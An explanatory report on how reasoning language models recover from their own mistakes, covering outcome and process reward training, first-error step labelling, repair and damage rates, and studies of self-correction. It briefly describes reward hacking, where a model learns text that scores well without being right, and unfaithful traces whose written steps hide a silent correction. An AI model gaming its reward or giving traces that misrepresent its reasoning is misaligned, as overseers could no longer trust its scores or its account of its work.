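# Recovery after a mistake in reasoning models: how it is trained, rewarded and measured

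## What recovery from a mistake means

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate work before it gives an answer. On a competition mathematics problem, it may produce thousands of words of algebra, false starts and checks before a one-line result. This intermediate text is the trace, which many papers call a chain of thought. Traces contain errors such as arithmetic slips, misread conditions and methods that cannot work. Recovery means identifying an error already made and correcting or abandoning the faulty work so that the rest is sound.

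Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number (the reward), and training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI writes in the safety documentation for its reasoning models that the models learn through this training to try different strategies and "recognize their mistakes".

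The simplest scoring rule is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a typical case. The model had to put its answer to a mathematics problem in a fixed format, such as a box, so that a simple program could check it. DeepSeek added a second reward for keeping to the format. Neither reward depends on whether the steps are right, so a trace with an error and a repair gets the same reward as a trace with no error.

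A process reward model is a separate model that developers train to score each step of a trace. They use its scores to rank finished answers or as a reward in training. In principle, it can reward a correction at the step where it happens. But the scores are only estimates, and training on them can push a model towards text that scores well without being right, which is known as reward hacking. DeepSeek left learned reward models out of its reasoning training for this reason.

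What counts as a step is partly a matter of convention. A model writes its trace as one continuous stream of text, and *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) points out that such a stream is hard to divide into distinct steps afterwards. Any "error rate per step" therefore depends on where the researcher divided the trace.

### The parts of recovery, and where it happens

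*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides correction into three tasks that researchers can test separately, corresponding to noticing, locating and repairing a mistake. In the first, the model judges whether a solution is correct. In the second, it is given a wrong solution and has to find the first wrong step. In the third, it has to correct the solution so that it reaches the right answer, with or without a hint about where the error is.

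The fourth part of recovery is carrying the repair through to the answer. A model can recompute a quantity correctly and then use the old value in its last line. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found this problem in agents, which are models that act through software tools. They planted a plausible but wrong tool result in the history of an e-commerce task and let ten models continue from there. The agents often failed to recognise that the value might be wrong. Those that did recognise it did not reliably fetch the value again, and some that fetched the right value still did not finish the task correctly. Adding a checking component made agents notice the error and refetch the value more often, but improved final success only a little.

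Researchers can also study recovery with one part removed. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), models were told only which of their answers were wrong, so they didn't have to notice the errors themselves. Across five models, accuracy was 1.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher than with unaided reflection, and much of the gain came from leaving right answers unchanged. Each question had four options, so a model that drops its wrong answer and guesses among the other three will be right a third of the time. Even a seemingly good correction rate on such a test may therefore involve no repair of the reasoning.

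Recovery takes place in three settings, and results from one do not automatically carry over to another.

The first kind of recovery is a second attempt on request. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which n leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7, and the model must find the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7. The first attempt correctly reduced this to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 but gave the remainder of 192 as 1. The model then received a fixed instruction to correct any errors there might be in its solution. The second attempt replaced 8 with 1, got 24, and gave the right remainder, 3. The model receives the same instruction after correct first attempts, so a second attempt can also turn a right answer into a wrong one.

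In a correction within one trace, the model reconsiders something it has written and changes course before giving any answer, without being prompted to. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that phrases opening with "wait" or "alternatively" often signal this reconsideration. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, reports that the habit emerged in DeepSeek-R1's training without explicit instruction. These phrases show that the model has begun to re-examine its work, but not that it had made an error or changed anything as a result.

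The remaining setting is the unannounced correction, where the model corrects an error without mentioning it in the trace. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that wrongly computes the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16 and later, without comment, adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides. The answer is right, but it does not follow from the written steps. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, call a recovery faithful if the text identifies the error and unfaithful if it does not. The frequency of unfaithful recovery depends heavily on where the errors come from. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) searched models' ordinary output and found it only on questions the model had probably seen in training, whereas *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning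 Models* (2026) found it often after inserting errors by hand.

### The four transitions

When a model gives a first answer and then a final one, each problem falls into one of four groups: right to right, right to wrong, wrong to right, or wrong to wrong. Two rates can be calculated from the number of problems in each group.

repair rate = (wrong to right) ÷ (wrong to right + wrong to wrong)

damage rate = (right to wrong) ÷ (right to right + right to wrong)

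The net gain is the change in accuracy. If *a* is the share of first answers that were right, then

net gain = (1 − *a*) × repair rate − *a* × damage rate

This follows from counting, so it holds exactly for any set of problems. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports the counts for a range of open models that each revised their own answers once. Two of them are useful to compare. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems, and BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

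| | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Right to right | 186 | 2,762 |
| Right to wrong | 44 | 159 |
| Wrong to right | 381 | 122 |
| Wrong to wrong | 708 | 227 |
| Accuracy of first answers | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Repair rate | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Damage rate | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Net gain (percentage points) | +25.5 | −1.1 |

The two models repaired wrong answers at the same rate, and the larger one damaged a much smaller share of its right answers. It still lost accuracy because it had many right answers to damage and few wrong ones to repair. According to *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026), revision raises accuracy only if the repair rate exceeds the damage rate times *a* ÷ (1 − *a*), where *a* is the share of first answers that are right. That multiplier is 3 when 75% of first answers are right and 19 when 95% are. At 95%, even repairing every wrong answer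 would not make up for a damage rate above 1 in 19. A strong model can therefore look bad at revising its answers mainly because most of its first answers were right.

Overall accuracy before and after revision doesn't show how often a model corrects wrong answers or how often it makes right answers wrong. Measuring those two rates requires a record of each problem. Reitich gives the example of a published result in which GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after reviewing its own work. The model could have corrected none of its nine wrong answers and lost 8 right ones, corrected all nine and lost 17, or done anything in between.

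Papers also differ in what they divide by. Kumar and colleagues report transitions as shares of all problems. Their untrained base model turned 4.6% of problems from wrong to right and 15.8% from right to wrong, as accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%. The conditional form instead divides repairs by the number of problems that were wrong at the start, and damage by the number that were right. For the same model, this gives a repair rate of 9.7% and a damage rate of 30%. Both forms are correct, but figures in one can't be compared directly with figures in the other. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) likewise divides by all attempts, while *Reflection or Re-Generation?* uses the conditional form and reports a "retention rate", which is one minus the damage rate. In this report, repair rate and damage rate always mean the conditional form.

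A second response can also look like a repair only because the grading program could not find an answer in the first one and marked it wrong. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) separated changes in readability from changes in the answers themselves, and found that readability moved the score more in the 12 combinations of model and task where unreadable answers were common. The Llama-3.1-8B column above may reflect this problem, since 17.4% is a very low first score for that model on grade-school arithmetic, and Zhang counted missing answers as wrong. Even a real change of answer doesn't prove much until it is compared with the result of a fresh attempt using the same amount of compute.

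### Why recovery matters over a long trace

If a model has a 2% chance of making an error at each step and never recovers, the chance that a 100-step trace stays free of error is 0.98^100, or about 13%. Halving the error rate to 1% raises this to 37%.

Now suppose that the model can return. At each step it is either on track or off track. On track, it slips with probability 0.02; off track, it returns with probability 0.3. If *p* is the probability of being on track at one step, the probability at the next step is

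0.98 × *p* + 0.3 × (1 − *p*)

This settles where slips and returns balance, at 0.02 × *p* = 0.3 × (1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 0.3 ÷ 0.32, or about 94%. A model that starts on track comes close to that level within about ten steps and then stays there, however long the trace. Even a return probability of 0.05 gives 71%, far more than the model would gain from halving its errors. (The 13% is the chance of never having slipped, and the 94% the chance of being on track at a given late step, whatever happened earlier. Without recovery the two are the same.)

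Several papers apply this calculation to repeated rounds of revision, where each "step" is a whole new answer. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same long-run share, and *MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to decide when to stop revising. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the prediction by estimating the two rates from a single round, and the resulting curve closely followed measured accuracy over five rounds. The paper adds that how accuracy improves in a long trace is still unknown. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) models the steps of a trace in a similar way, but treats the fit as an empirical question. For traces, the 94% is therefore an illustration of the arithmetic, not an estimate.

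It assumes that the rates stay constant, which may not be true. Experiments cited in *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) found that, in some models, errors left in the context can cause further errors. Return is also likely to be rarer on hard problems, where the model may lack the knowledge needed for a repair.

The other assumption is that every error can be undone. If one error in ten is permanent and everything else stays the same, the chance of being on track at step 100 drops from 94% to about 78%, and at step 1,000 it is about 14%. Recovery from ordinary errors still helps, but over a long enough run the model will almost certainly make a permanent one.

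### Adapting to mistakes on long tasks

The best-known evidence that recovery matters in practice is *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The paper measures each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. This horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, to around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. The paper attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and to better adaptation to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use.

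The evidence that newer models recover better from mistakes is suggestive but thin. METR researchers labelled 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 version from 2023 and 32 by o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model series. Twelve of the GPT-4 runs failed because the model repeated an action that had already failed, compared with only 2 of the o1 runs. In one debugging task, an older model introduced a misplaced backslash and never fixed it, while a newer one, after several botched edits, stopped patching the file and rewrote it from scratch. But o1's failures came from harder tasks, and in 16 of them it abandoned the task too early, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The two models also ran in different software. GPT-4's software proposed one command at a time, whereas o1's generated six candidates and scored them before acting, which might by itself break some loops.

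Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, drew a less favorable conclusion from the same data. Agents' success fell with task length roughly as it would if they had a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human, so that doubling the length squares the probability of success. To Ord, this suggested that the tasks consist of many subtasks, where failing any one means failing the task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. Human success fell more slowly, from about 50% at an hour and a half to just above 20% at twelve hours, where a constant failure rate predicts about 6%. People may be better at fixing earlier failures, though Ord notes that pooling people of differing skill would produce a similar curve.

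A near-constant rate of decline in a model's chance of success does not by itself show that the model recovers poorly from mistakes. In the calculation above, where one slip in ten is permanent, the model recovers from most of its errors and its chance of success still declines this way. Such a decline shows that unrecoverable errors occur at a steady rate, but the model may still recover from many others.

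Ord's remark also concerned the agents of early 2025. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with the METR researcher David Rein, cites a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. By October 2026, *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) was excluding models with horizons above 16 hours from its trend line, following its source's fitting rule. It is hard to say how much of that growth is due to recovery. As *The Ineliminable Anchor* notes, the horizon includes an agent's own recovery during a run, so a longer horizon may reflect fewer mistakes, better recovery, or both.

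## Supervision that stops at the first error

A process reward model learns to score steps by training on solutions in which a person or program has marked steps right or wrong. In most of this training data, the marks end at the first wrong step. Recovery can only come after an error, so the data contain almost no labelled examples of it.

### Why the labels stop there

The convention goes back to *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI paper that compared two ways of training a model to grade solutions to competition mathematics problems. One grader was trained only on whether each final answer was right (outcome supervision), and the other on whether each step was right (process supervision). A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions, and hired labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, with neutral for steps that were valid but misleading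 or unhelpful. The dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

For about the first 5% of the labels, the labellers marked several alternative next steps at each point, and could write their own if all the alternatives were negative. The solution then continued from a positive step picked at random, or from a neutral one if there were no positive ones. This was slow, and solutions often continued through reasonable steps without making progress. For the rest of the dataset, the labellers read complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step.

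Lightman and colleagues give two reasons for stopping at the first error. First, it keeps the comparison between the two graders simple. On a correct solution, both graders get the same information, that every step is right. On an incorrect one, both are told that there is a mistake, and the process grader is also told where the first one is. Labels on later steps would have given the process grader a further advantage. Second, it adds little work for the labeller. Without an answer key, checking whether a solution is correct already means looking for its first mistake, so labelling up to that point takes a person about as much work as grading the solution.

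Neither reason concerns the value of the later steps, and the dataset would have held few recoveries anyway, because the researchers mostly showed labellers wrong-answer solutions that the current grader had rated highly. Only 13.2% of the solutions in the main phase ended correctly. The researchers also used the grader only to pick the best of many finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, the process grader picked a correct one 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome grader.

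Later papers defend the convention on different grounds. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProcessBench*, a test of 3,400 solutions in which a model must find the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. They argue that it is unclear whether to call the steps after an error right or wrong. For example, if a step gives *x* = 2 when *x* is really 3, the next steps may follow the rules of algebra but use the wrong number.

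People found it hard to agree on even the first error. Three experts with doctoral-level training read each solution, and up to two more read it if they disagreed. The researchers kept a solution only if three experts gave the same answer. They discarded about 30% of the solutions, although the experts could consult reference solutions.

Papers from 2026 still use the ambiguity argument. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, use no human labels but still train their model to find the first error because of this ambiguity. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, call the correctness of steps after the first error ill-defined and label prefixes instead. A prefix is wrong if it contains any error, so after one mistake every longer prefix is wrong too. In an appendix, they concede that a later correction breaks this rule.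 They suggest removing the retracted steps and scoring what remains, but did not test this.

The argument works well for a step that builds on the error. It is much weaker for a step that points out that *x* should have been 3 and recomputes the result, since there is little doubt that this step is right. The ambiguity is a reason to leave some later steps unlabelled, but not all of them.

Whether supervision should stop at the first error also depends on the subject. *BioPRM* (2026), which checks the steps of laboratory protocols, allows several wrong steps in one protocol and does not count an unchanged later step as wrong just because an earlier one was. A protocol step can more easily be right on its own than a line in a derivation.

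Conventions also differ on where the first error is. *LeanPRM* (2026) marks the first step that lacks a justification, whereas *ProcessBench* counts a missing justification only if it affects the validity of the solution. The *LeanPRM* model flagged a step before the one labelled in *ProcessBench* 158 times at one training checkpoint and 379 times at a later one. *LeanPRM* attributes most of its shortfall on that benchmark to the difference in conventions, but does not test this explanation.

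### What the loss leaves out

Let *r*ₜ be the probability that the process reward model gives to step *t* being right, having read the problem and the steps up to and including *t*. If the first error is at step *j*, Gadetsky and colleagues write the log-likelihood of the label as

log *r*₁ + log *r*₂ + … + log *r*ⱼ₋₁ + log(1 − *r*ⱼ)

If there is no error, the sum includes log *r*ₜ for every step. The loss, which training reduces, is the negative of this sum. When the first error is at step *j*, the loss includes no score after that step, so its gradient with respect to those later scores is zero. Each score also depends only on the text before it, so deleting everything after the first error would not change the training update.

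As traces get longer, a larger share of each one goes unused. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) points out that if the chance of an error is the same at every step, the position of the first error follows a geometric distribution. With a 2% chance per step, as in the earlier calculation, a 100-step trace has about 43 labelled steps on average. A 1,000-step trace has about 50, so 95% of its steps have no labels.

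This example shows how different labelling schemes handle a recovery. The problem is to find the total price of three notebooks at $4 each and five pens at $2 each. The scores in the last column are invented.

| Step | First error only | Every later step wrong | Error propagation and cessation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Add the cost of the notebooks to the cost of the pens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
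| 2. The notebooks cost 3 × 4 = 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 3. The pens cost 5 × 2 = 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 4. The total is 12 + 12 = 24 | none | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 5. But 5 × 2 is 10, so the total is 22 | none | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 6. The answer is $22 | none | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |

*AutoPRM* (2024) labels every step after the first significant error as wrong, and Jia and colleagues do the same for one of their comparison models. In *Beyond the First Error* (2025), Yang, He and colleagues use a scheme called error propagation and cessation, which labels a step as wrong if it builds on an error and as right if it corrects the error or starts a sound new approach.

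With the scores in the table, the loss is 0.21 for first-error labels, 5.73 if every later step is labeled wrong, and 0.59 for propagation and cessation. Most of the 5.73 comes from steps 5 and 6, which are correct. For a standard classifier, the gradient on a step's raw score (before conversion to a probability) is the probability minus the label. First-error labels leave step 5 unlabeled, so its gradient is zero. With propagation and cessation, the gradient is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, which raises the score slightly. If every later step is labeled wrong, it is 0.9 − 0 = 0.9, which lowers the score sharply. For recovery, labeling every later step wrong is worse than leaving those steps unlabeled, because it trains the model to treat a valid correction as a mistake.

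Other definitions find no error in this trace. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) defines a wrong step as one that no solution with a right answer can contain. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to find the first "wrong state", from which the trace can no longer reach the right answer. The example trace does reach the right answer, so under both definitions all six of its labels would be 1, even though it says that 5 × 2 is 12. It is reasonable to predict whether a trace can still reach the right answer, but a model that learns to do this is not trained to flag an error that the trace later repairs.

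### How the step scores are combined

To choose between whole solutions, a developer has to reduce the step scores to one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives the probability that every step is right. They also tried the lowest score, but the product worked best. Jia and colleagues call the lowest score and the product the usual choices. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the average for most of the models they compare. Yang and colleagues use the score of the last step.

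For a recovered trace, this choice can matter more than the scores. The next table compares the trace above with two others. One makes the same error but never repairs it, and its steps score 0.95, 0.95, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The other is mediocre and scores 0.6 at every step.

| Way of combining | Recovered trace | Unrepaired trace | Mediocre trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.015 | 0.0007 | 0.047 |
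| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.6 |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The minimum gives the recovered and unrepaired traces the same score, because both contain the same bad step. The product gives them different scores but still ranks the mediocre trace above the recovered one. Only the average and the last step rank the recovered trace first. Failing to do so is a flaw in the product and the minimum if the aim is to find a right answer and the traces correct themselves, but not if the aim is to find a solution without errors.

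Using the last step's score does not solve this problem, because that score depends on how the model's training data was labeled. If every step from the first error onward was labeled wrong, a well-trained model would give the recovered trace a low score at the end too. If labeling stopped at the first error, the model's scores on later steps are extrapolations.

Last-step scoring also doesn't help during a search. In beam search, a program extends several partial solutions one step at a time and keeps only those with the highest scores. The example trace's latest score after step 4 is 0.2, so the program would probably drop the trace before it reached the correction.

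### Labelling past the first error

Yang and colleagues tested whether existing process reward models could handle solutions that correct themselves. They put together two sets of solutions with right final answers, one in which every step was right and one in which errors were made and then corrected. The table shows how often three open models judged the solutions to be correct.

| Process reward model | Error-free solutions | Self-corrected solutions |
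|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

The gaps are large for two of the three models, but they are hard to interpret exactly. The paper does not give the size of either set. Self-corrected solutions may also be longer or come from harder problems, which could lower the scores regardless of the self-correction. The description of the test also does not explain how step scores were converted into a verdict on the whole solution, and the example above shows that this can decide the result.

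To train a better model, the researchers gave a reasoning model the correct final answer and had it label every step by the propagation and cessation rules. They used 1.7 million samples labelled this way to train a process reward model with 7 billion parameters. Applying the rules evidently takes some skill, since people who checked the labels accepted 96.3% of those from OpenAI's o1 but only 66.8% of those from GPT-4o.

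In one of their examples, the task is to find which of five runners had the second-highest average speed. At step 5 of 11, the trace divides 4 by 2.5 and gets 0.625 instead of 1.6. Steps 6 and 7 rank the runners using the wrong speed. Step 8 opens with "Wait, let's recheck", divides the numbers the wrong way round and confirms the mistake. Step 9 also opens with "wait", but finds that the speed cannot be 0.625 and corrects the ranking. The labels are 0 for step 8 and 1 for step 9. First-error labels would have ended at step 5, so they could not have taught a model that the first check failed and the second worked.

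The new model did better than the others on most measures. When it picked the best of 64 solutions to each problem in MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, it was right 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the next-best model. On the 2024 AIME, a harder competition with 30 problems, it tied for first at 26.7%. Models were also scored on judging single steps, using F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms. The new model scored 0.828, and the best of the others scored 0.768.

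The step-level result needs some care because o1 and human annotators labelled the 800 test solutions using the same rules as in the training data. The other models had learned different conventions, so they would have lost points wherever those conventions disagreed with the test labels.

The most informative result is a comparison in which the researchers cut their own labels off at the first error. They trained one model on the same solutions with truncated labels, and another on truncated labels from more solutions, so that the total number of labels matched the full set. Choosing from 64 solutions on MATH500, the three models scored as follows:

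- truncated labels, same solutions: 78.0%
- truncated labels, more solutions: 79.2%
- full labels: 79.2%

With 16 or 32 solutions to choose from, the model with more truncated labels scored slightly higher. On the AIME, the model with full labels scored higher, 23.3% to 16.7% with 64 solutions, but that is a difference of two problems.

So the later labels are useful mainly because they provide more training data per solution. These results give little evidence that they taught the model anything that extra first-error labels could not. But the comparison measured only how well the models picked solutions with correct answers. A test of whether they could tell a real repair from a failed one, as in steps 8 and 9 above, might have given a different result.

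### Labels from sampled continuations

Human labels are expensive, so many developers generate labels automatically. They usually cut a solution off after a given step, have a model finish it several times, and see how often it reaches the right answer. A "soft" label is the share of continuations that succeed, and a "hard" label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. Math-Shepherd, the dataset used to train one of the models in the table above, uses labels generated this way.

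A hard label can mark a false step as right, because a continuation can succeed by repairing the error. Suppose the model continues from step 3 of the pens problem, repairs the error in one continuation out of ten, and otherwise gets the answer wrong. The chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds, so that the false step is labelled right, is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. If the model repairs the error a quarter of the time, the chance rises to 90%. Mislabelling becomes more likely with more continuations or with a model that is better at recovering.

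A good step can also get a label of 0 if the model that continues from it is too weak to finish the problem. Yang and colleagues had two models label the same 1,000 solutions in this way, and the hard labels agreed on only 79% of steps. Agreement was lower for longer solutions.

In January 2026, Xie and colleagues proposed a fix for wrong steps that get labelled correct. For each continuation that reaches the right answer, a second language model checks whether a later step explicitly corrects the step being labelled. If so, the continuation counts as a failure for that step, and the label is otherwise computed as before. They compared the labels with human ones from PRM800K, using seven different models to write the continuations. With a 7-billion-parameter model doing the checking, the F1 score rose for all seven, by 3.3 to 16.4 points.

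Better labels also improved the process reward model. Its average F1 score on *ProcessBench* rose from 30.4 to 44.3, and to 57.4 when the researchers also let the model revise labels it strongly disagreed with. In one example, a solution treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The model scored this step 88.9 out of 100 when trained on the original labels and 42.6 when trained on the corrected ones.

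The judge looks only for explicit corrections, so an unannounced correction would still make the wrong step look right. *ProcessBench* scores only the first error, so the improvement shows that the model got better at finding mistakes, but not how it scores the steps that repair them.

One can also argue for keeping the sampled labels but interpreting them differently. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) distinguish models that judge whether a step is correct from models that estimate the chance of reaching the right answer. The label from sampled continuations naturally measures that chance, so a high value after a wrong step is correct if the model tends to recover. The estimate should also rise when a trace repairs an error, which gives the repair some credit.

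*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a process reward model for writing software tests. It usually judges a step by how much the success rate of continuations changes from the previous step. If no continuation succeeded before the step, the step counts as right when at least half succeed after it. A step that rescues a failing attempt can therefore get a positive label. Human reviewers checked 450 of the step labels and changed 46, about 10%.

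### Whether truncated labels teach nothing about recovery

First-error step labels train a model to detect and locate mistakes, both of which recovery requires, but not to repair them, since the loss contains no term for any step after the error. A process reward model may also classify a correct step after an error as correct because it resembles the correct steps before errors in its training data. Duan and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, whose training labels were filtered using a language model's judgement of the first error, still accepted 88% of the self-corrected solutions.

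This carry-over is not reliable. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a process reward model on PRM800K alone and used its score for the last step to choose among solutions from six different models. For five of the models, its choices were more accurate than a single random solution. For the sixth, which had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's traces, its choices lowered accuracy from 51.6% to 46.0%. A grader trained only on whether final answers were right reached 62.4% on the same model's solutions. This is one model out of six, but the result is what one would expect if long, self-correcting traces are unlike the solutions covered by the process reward model's labels.

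Gan and colleagues criticise labels that stop at the first error and propose a model that allows for repair. At each step it predicts two probabilities: that the step breaks a sound line of reasoning, and that it repairs an unsound one. If *p*ₜ is the probability that the reasoning is sound after step *t*, then

*p*ₜ = (1 − breakₜ) × *p*ₜ₋₁ + repairₜ × (1 − *p*ₜ₋₁)

This is the same calculation as for slips and returns over a long trace, except that the two rates now depend on each step's content. If the repair probability is always zero, *p*ₜ is the product of the terms (1 − break), so multiplying step scores means assuming that no error is ever repaired.

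PRM800K has hardly any labels for learning the repair probability, so the researchers added solutions labelled only by whether the final answer is right. The label applies to *p* at the last step. That value depends on every earlier break and repair, so the gradient reaches all of them. A right answer generally raises the repair probability at steps where the reasoning was probably unsound beforehand, and a wrong answer lowers it, so no one has to mark where the repair took place.

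Allowing for repair helped modestly. Fixing the repair probability at zero lowered accuracy by 3.3 points in beam search and by 0.8 points when choosing among finished solutions. Blocking the gradient from the final answer to the earlier steps lowered beam search accuracy by 6.7 points. Much of the benefit seems to come from letting the outcome affect the earlier scores, and only part from modelling repair.

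The same reasoning applies to the model that writes the traces. If developers train it by reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, a right answer makes the whole trace more likely, including everything after the first error. DeepSeek-R1 learned to reconsider this way, without any step labels. But the feedback is crude, and in the pens problem it would reinforce both the mistake in step 3 and the correction in step 5.

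## Second attempts without outside feedback

When a model is asked to try again without being told whether its first answer was right, researchers call the second attempt intrinsic self-correction. The model gets no test results, search results or hints, so any improvement has to come from reconsidering the problem.

### The early dispute

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a model write an answer, comment on it and rewrite it using the comments, for up to four rounds. They tried this on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and reported an average improvement of about 20 percentage points.

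Mathematics contributed almost nothing to that average. The three models gained 0, 0.2 and 0.2 points on grade-school mathematics, whereas in a dialogue task evaluators preferred GPT-4's revised reply to its original 74.6% of the time. For 94% of the mathematics solutions, ChatGPT commented that everything looked good. The gain in mathematics rose to more than 5 points when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

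Papers on two other methods, RCI and Reflexion, had reported large gains on reasoning problems. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, attributed those gains to the use of correct answers during revision. Both methods compared each answer with the correct one and stopped revising once they matched, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of revision with and without this stopping rule on datasets including CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

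| | First answer | Revised, with answer key | Revised, without answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 on GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 on GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 on CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

As with the four-option test described earlier, guessing could explain much of the gain with the answer key. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so guessing among the options not yet rejected would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9% within two rounds.

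One round of review lowered Llama-2-70B's accuracy on GSM8K by 4 to 18.5 points, depending on which of three review prompts it received. None of the prompts that Huang and colleagues tried on Llama-2 or GPT-4-Turbo raised accuracy.

*Self-Refine* had a different problem. One task was to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt did not clearly say to use all of them, while the feedback prompt asked the model to look for missing ones. With these prompts, revision raised GPT-3.5's coverage of the concepts from 53.0% to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues put the full instruction in the first prompt, the first attempt covered 81.8%, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

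They also compared methods on GSM8K using nine responses per problem. A popular method in which several copies of a model criticise each other's answers scored 83.0%, while a majority vote among independent answers scored 88.2%.

In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed work up to May 2024 and found no major study in which a model corrected itself on general tasks through prompting alone, under fair conditions. They considered a test fair if the first answer was the best the model could give with the information available to the reviewer. They saw feedback as the bottleneck because models could revise well when given reliable comments but could not reliably write such comments themselves.

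The exceptions were tasks where checking is much easier than answering. If the task is to name politicians born in New York, for example, the model can check each name separately.

### Finding a mistake and repairing it

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues tested this explanation. They collected 2,186 traces that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically, and labelled the first mistake in each, if there was one. GPT-4, the best of five models, gave the right location (or correctly reported no mistake) 52.9% of the time. Human annotators without special expertise agreed with each other almost perfectly.

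More thorough checking did not solve this. When models reasoned about each step separately, they were more likely to report mistakes in traces that had none.

For the repair test, the researchers cut each trace just before its first wrong step, had PaLM 2 write a different step there, and let it finish. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle. Cutting at a random step instead corrected 5% to 22%.

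The paper's title somewhat overstates this result. PaLM 2 did not see the wrong step when it wrote the new one, so it was retrying from the last correct step rather than correcting an error it could see. Most wrong answers also stayed wrong. Still, the experiment shows that knowing where to restart is useful.

A model can also correct a wrong answer without recognising that it is wrong. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 15 of its 148 wrong answers as wrong, but fixed 43 when asked to check and correct them. GPT-3.5 recognised 137 of its 168 but fixed only 45. Solving the problem again can produce the right answer even if the model cannot identify the error in the first one.

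These two models made fewer repairs when they were told where they themselves had located the error. Claude's repairs fell from 43 to 19 and GPT-3.5's from 45 to 26. The models' guesses may have drawn attention to the wrong step, whereas the locations given in Tyen and colleagues' repair test were correct. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reported that models still struggled to find the first error in students' solutions, even when given a reference solution.

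### Results on newer models

By 2026, the results of unaided revision looked better. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3 Pro and several other models. Revision raised the models' average score on every benchmark, though not every model's score.

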